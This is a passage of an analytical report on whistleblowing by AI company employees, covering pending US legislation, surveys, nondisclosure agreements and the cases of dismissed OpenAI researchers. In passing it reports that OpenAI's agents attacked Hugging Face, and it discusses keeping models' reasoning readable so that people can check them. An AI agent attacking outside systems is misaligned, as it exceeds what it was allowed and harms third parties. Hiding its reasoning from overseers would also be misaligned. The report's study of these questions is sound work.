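On the narrower reading, even double back pay would not replace what she lost. A court could make up the difference through other compensation, but Gitau and colleagues say case law on unvested equity is unsettled. They want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

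The bill would stop a company from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against someone who had already made a protected report, but it would not clearly forbid the company from putting a misleading clause in the agreement. Gitau and colleagues recommend copying the SEC's rule, which prohibits employers from impeding a report at all. This change seems sensible because an employee who believes her contract forbids reporting may never learn that the clause is unenforceable.

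They also recommend letting courts intervene as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation has occurred. The bill may already partly provide for this, because it borrows its complaint procedure from a law on airline employees, under which the Department of Labor can order an employer to reinstate someone before a full hearing.

### Where the bill stands

Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to get the original bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Legal 500's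 *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that the defence bill's future was uncertain by mid-November because Democrats had won both chambers and the outgoing Congress had little time left. Bills lapse if they have not passed when a Congress ends in January, and their sponsors then have to reintroduce them.

Congress could also weaken developers' existing protection. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It included protections for whistleblowers but would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft's authors later split it into several bills. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New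 York and Illinois would come under federal control.

It is unclear whether this would affect SB 53's whistleblower protections. They are in California's Labor Code, separate from the rules on how companies manage AI risks, and the draft would have left some general state laws in force. But the protections apply only to frontier AI companies, so a court might not treat them as general employment law. They also protect people who report violations of the state's AI rules, and would be much weaker if those rules no longer applied.

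By November, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state AI laws less strict than the bill itself, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

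## How far do the findings apply to AI developers under nondisclosure agreements?

No study seems to have measured how often AI developers report again after retaliation, or even how many say they would. Findings about other workers only partly apply to them. The belief that reporting is futile probably discourages AI developers at least as much as it does other workers. But the measured effect of harm is a poor guide to the effect of a nondisclosure agreement, which can keep people from making even a first report. The direct evidence is mainly a few interviews and the public accounts of people who left AI companies.

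### Surveys and interviews

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports people who want to report problems at AI companies. With Coventry University, it designed an anonymous survey for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, Meta and xAI. The questions cover what concerns people might raise, what stops them, how concerns are evaluated and which channels exist. The listed topics don't include whether people who have already reported would do so again. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results or sample size seem to be public yet.

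AIWI has also interviewed current and former staff, though it doesn't say how many. According to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One employee felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using it, but thought dismissal unlikely. If that expectation is common, a survey that asks only about dismissal or demotion would miss much of what AI developers fear. AIWI was campaigning for companies to publish their policies, so it had reason to choose quotations showing distrust.

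AIWI says it has reviewed more than 70 cases in AI and technology and published 22 of them. Six involve named people, and 16 involve anonymous sources who spoke to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. We can't tell how many of the anonymous sources had reported before, and the same person could be the source in two of the cases. AIWI writes that the named people all tried internal channels first, but its case list shows an internal step for only four of the six.

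Lukasz Krupski, one of the named people, reported safety problems at Tesla, first internally and later to regulators and the public. AIWI says that Tesla put him under surveillance and sanctioned him, that he won two legal cases and about £10,000, and that he is still unemployed. His case shows that someone can persist through retaliation, but his work at a carmaker differs a good deal from developing AI models.

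### Speaking out after dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in spring 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* gives his account. He wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models and methods, and shared it with colleagues and a few leaders. After a major security incident, he also sent it to a couple of board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning.

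Several months later, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner over a document he had shared with outside researchers, which the company said contained sensitive information. Aschenbrenner says he had removed anything sensitive, and that OpenAI told him it would have warned him instead of dismissing him if he had not sent the board the memo. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star.

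In June 2024, Aschenbrenner escalated his security concerns by repeating them in a podcast interview. He no longer worked at OpenAI, so the company could not fire him for it. He alluded to a security breach there, but the details came from two other people, who spoke to the New York Times anonymously.

In the most recent cases, in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had argued inside the company against building models whose reasoning people can't read. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to check what the models are doing. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak had complained internally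 that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would not get enough access to investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Wang had signed a petition to slow AI development.

OpenAI was also investigating a leak about the design of its latest model. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher. The company dismissed all three about a week later. They deny sharing confidential information and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. On 8 October they published a letter urging the company to keep its models' reasoning readable and to honour its promise to admit outside auditors.

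OpenAI denies that it punished the fired employees for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It also told NPR that they had violated policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Without the evidence from that investigation, outsiders can't tell whether the firings were retaliation.

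These four people are the clearest examples of AI developers who raised a concern, say their employer punished them for it, and then spoke again. All four worked for OpenAI. When they spoke again, they repeated their earlier concerns, and none is known to have reported a different wrong later. We can't estimate from these cases how common this is, because a developer who was dismissed and then kept quiet would probably never come to public attention.

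Other well-known critics don't belong in this group. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity, but neither KJZZ nor Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had retaliated against him. William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024, signed the Right to Warn letter that June and testified to the US Senate in September, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. He made repeated disclosures, but AIWI describes no retaliation against him.

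### Different people and different concerns

Park and Lewis surveyed only external whistleblowers whose names had become public, so their results are more relevant to the four OpenAI researchers than to the many developers who take a concern to a manager. The 2013 survey of American company employees is probably a better guide for those developers, but it covered all kinds of private-sector employees, few of whom would have had an AI developer's pay or skills.

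*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is the main attempt to draw lessons for AI, but it had to use well-known cases from other industries, dating from 1978 to 2020. The whistleblowers' average age was 45, while the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 were 27, 28 and 32. Younger people have more of their careers to lose but also more time to recover, so we can't say which way this age difference would change the results.

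How far the findings apply may depend more on what is reported than on who reports it. Most whistleblower research concerns wrongdoing, such as fraud or corruption, but AI developers often warn about designs and decisions that are legal. A regulator can confirm that a meat plant relabelled old chicken, but if OpenAI takes Balesni's advice and keeps its models' reasoning readable, nobody will learn whether unreadable reasoning would have caused a disaster. Developers may therefore never get the vindication that helps some other whistleblowers stand by their decision.

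The finding that people are less likely to report when they think it is futile probably applies to AI developers too. The effect may well be stronger for lawful dangers, because often no authority can order the company to stop. However, the stakes might outweigh a low chance of success. Balesni has written that he thinks AI is more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Someone who believes that could reasonably report despite little hope that it will help and a serious risk of losing their job. It is unknown whether the harm from retaliation discourages people less when they fear a catastrophe.

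### Why a threat is different from harm

Park and Lewis's figure of a 0.207-point drop in willingness per point of harm is not a sound basis for estimating what happens when a contract threatens a developer's equity.

Everyone in the survey had already reported wrongdoing, so it left out people whom threats had stopped from reporting. AIWI cites a forum post estimating that over 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreements, so this group could be large. A survey of people who spoke out would include Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, but miss nearly all of those who signed and kept quiet.

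The equation gives an absurd result for these people, because their silence would raise their predicted willingness to speak. Someone who signed and never criticised OpenAI has suffered no harm from reporting, so her harm score would be 1. If she were average in other respects, the equation would predict a willingness of about 4.6 out of 5, higher than for similar people who reported and were badly harmed.

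Past harm and threatened harm also affect decisions differently. A developer who lost a job after reporting may have learned that reporting is risky, but no longer has that job to lose when deciding whether to report again. The developer may still have equity that the company can take away.

In an invented example, a contract discourages most people from reporting but leaves the most determined ones undeterred.

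| Invented example | No threat to equity | Threat to equity |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who see a danger | 100 | 100 |
| Developers who report it | 60 | 20 |
| Of those who report, those willing to report again | 48 (80%) | 18 (90%) |

The threat cuts the number of reports by two thirds, yet a survey of only the people who still reported would find more willingness to report again than before the threat. High willingness among AI whistleblowers could therefore mean that only very committed people speak up.

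Kokotajlo's decision shows that a contract can matter before someone knows what they would criticise. When he refused to sign, he wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth to keep that option. Someone who expects to have little to say would see little reason to give up so much, even if she would later have discovered something important.

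### What happens when agreements weaken

Changes in the law offer better evidence about nondisclosure agreements than surveys of whistleblowers do. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) examined how employees' reviews of their employers on the website Glassdoor changed after three American states passed laws that stopped employers from using such agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. The first of these laws took effect in 2019.

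Average ratings fell by about 5%, and employees included more negative information in their reviews. They also became less likely to hide parts of their identity when sharing it, which suggests that they were less afraid of retaliation. Work-related complaints to federal agencies, which are closer to whistleblowing than online reviews are, also rose.

A 5% fall in the average rating could reflect a large change in who speaks. Suppose that satisfied employees give four stars, dissatisfied ones give two, and the average is 3.5. A quarter of the reviews then come from dissatisfied employees, and their share would have to rise to about 34% for the average to fall by 5%. If satisfied employees posted as often as before, dissatisfied ones would be posting about 50% more reviews. Employees may instead have posted as often as before but more candidly, in which case fewer new people would have spoken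 up.

The effect may not come only from weaker agreements. In a later summary, Sockin and colleagues note that the laws also strengthened employees' protection against retaliation, so we can't separate the two effects. The laws concerned unlawful conduct, so we can learn little from them about AI developers' agreements that cover trade secrets or lawful but dangerous decisions. Reviewing a bad manager is also much less risky than disclosing a model's test results.

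News coverage changed in the same direction. In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) compared companies affected by such laws with a control group. The affected companies received significantly more coverage, particularly about legal issues and social responsibility, and the articles became more negative. The increase was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility. The best-known AI companies have at least the visibility, so weaker agreements could plausibly lead to more news from inside them.

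This research shows that agreements stop some people from speaking, which surveys of whistleblowers alone can't show. None of it shows whether the people who did speak had reported before.

An agreement can also deter people when a court would never enforce it. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) studied noncompete agreements, which forbid people to join a competitor after they leave. Employees tended to believe that noncompetes, including their own, were enforceable even when they clearly were not. This belief probably led some of them to turn down better jobs.

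If people make the same mistake about nondisclosure agreements, a safety tester in California might think her contract forbids her to write to the Attorney General, although SB 53 protects such a report. The mistake may be less common among AI developers, who can usually afford a lawyer and have heard a lot about OpenAI's agreements. It may also be less common among people reporting a second time, because they have probably had legal advice during the first dispute. The contract could therefore deter them less than it did before, even if they have become more cautious in other ways.

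A majority of American private-sector employers now use nondisclosure or nondisparagement agreements, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*, so many people in earlier surveys of American employees had probably signed one. AI developers differ from those employees more in how much equity they could lose and how much of their everyday work is secret than in having signed a nondisclosure agreement.

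### Finding another job

Retaliation usually costs whistleblowers a lot of income, but AI developers may recover faster. Beri and Baker found that reporting damaged career prospects in 43% to 57% of their cases. The figure is a range because some information was missing. Few of the South African interviewees had found other work in their field.

Seven of the 13 signatories of the Right to Warn letter gave their names, and AIWI identified the current jobs of six. Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton run research organisations, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler work at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind. Carroll Wainwright works for an organisation he has not named. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed, started a hedge fund, and Fortune (2025) reports that investors think his essays and early bets showed unusual foresight.

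Lost income therefore probably has a weaker effect on well-known AI developers' willingness to report again. But the signatories had not been dismissed for leaking. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they care a great deal about secrecy. If OpenAI tells a competitor that someone mishandled sensitive information, that person may find it much harder to get a similar job than Saunders or Ziegler did. Aschenbrenner's success in finance doesn't show that another AI company would have hired him.

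### Access after leaving

Whistleblowers who leave their field rarely see new wrongdoing there, and this is an especially serious obstacle to new reports by AI developers. The inspector who leaves the meat plant can still see chicken labels in a shop, but outsiders can't see a company's unreleased models or internal tests. A former developer's knowledge also goes out of date quickly as companies replace their models, so she can repeat an old warning for years without knowing whether it still applies.

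Of the seven named signatories, only Saunders, Ziegler and Nanda are known to work at a company that builds frontier models. They could discover a new danger there, while the others would usually depend on what companies publish or what current employees tell them.

Working for an outside evaluator could restore some of this access. Anthropic has agreed to give staff at METR, one such evaluator, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees, except to information such as the designs of its models. A dismissed developer who joined METR might therefore regain some access to an AI company's internal information. She would probably have to sign another confidentiality agreement, though, and the companies could influence what she published. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of METR's findings from a similar arrangement.

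### Legal protection

Too few AI developers have publicly tested the relevant laws to show whether satisfaction with legal protection makes them more willing to report again. AIWI notes that nobody has disclosed whether the Securities and Exchange Commission acted on the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements. If the complainants haven't heard either, they may have concluded that reporting is futile even though the law allowed it.

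The 2026 dismissals also show how narrow the protection can be. If Balesni counts as a covered employee under SB 53 and had described a specific catastrophic danger to the board member, that conversation might have been a protected report. His messages to an outside researcher would not have been protected, because SB 53 doesn't list outside researchers as recipients. OpenAI says it dismissed the three over how they handled information, so a court would have to decide which conversations led to the dismissals. Other whistleblowers face the same problem, but it is likely to be especially common among safety researchers, who often need to work with outsiders.

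AI companies also differ in how clearly they say that their agreements can't be used to block safety reports. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, scored them on this. According to AIWI, in January 2026 Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0. These scores measure what companies have published, and no one has shown that employees at the higher-scoring companies report more.

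### Are AI developers more willing than other workers?

Several things could make AI developers more willing to report again. They can often find other work, and many believe the stakes are extremely high. They are also less alone than most whistleblowers. Most of the South Koreans in Park and Lewis's survey had acted alone, but the three dismissed researchers say that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 petition for an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Colleagues who share a concern can support each other, and a company can't easily dismiss 400 people.

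However, signing a petition is much less risky than reporting one's own employer. Wang guessed in a post, quoted in Mowshowitz's article *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that the petition's 1,386 signatories were 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier AI companies. The number who would risk their own job over a second report must be far smaller.

The argument that AI developers are less willing to report wrongdoing rests largely on what they still have to lose. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at any time, and that staff could lose large future payouts. Internal reports also go through the company's legal team, which would defend the company in a dispute. Many employees elsewhere can also be dismissed at any time, but few have as much equity at stake.

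The Right to Warn signatures fit this account. AIWI's description of the 13 signatories gives the following breakdown.

| | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 | 4 |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 |

Most of the signers who still worked at an AI company hid their names, while most of those who had left did not. Thirteen people are too few to establish a general pattern, and the group includes only people who were willing to sign. But we would expect this difference if employees feared losing their jobs and equity more than breaking the confidentiality agreements that still bound them after they left.

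Anonymity may also be less secure than it was. In a case that AIWI dates to February 2026, OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT to compare news stories containing leaked information with internal messages and documents, to identify who had access to that information. An employee whom the company has already warned would probably be among the first suspects after another leak, even if she had nothing to do with it. She therefore has a reason to stay quiet that someone reporting for the first time doesn't have.

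Dismissals can also discourage colleagues from speaking up. Korbak says people still at OpenAI have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. His account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but it fits the American survey, in which fear or knowledge of retaliation was a common reason for not reporting wrongdoing.

The evidence suggests that whether AI developers are more or less willing than other workers to report again depends on the kind of report. Former employees with good job prospects are probably more willing than most whistleblowers to repeat a warning in public, as Aschenbrenner and the three researchers did. Current employees are probably less willing to make a second report that depends on confidential evidence, especially about a danger that involves no lawbreaking. Aschenbrenner described his fears about OpenAI's security under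 his own name, but the people who gave the New York Times the details of the breach asked not to be named.
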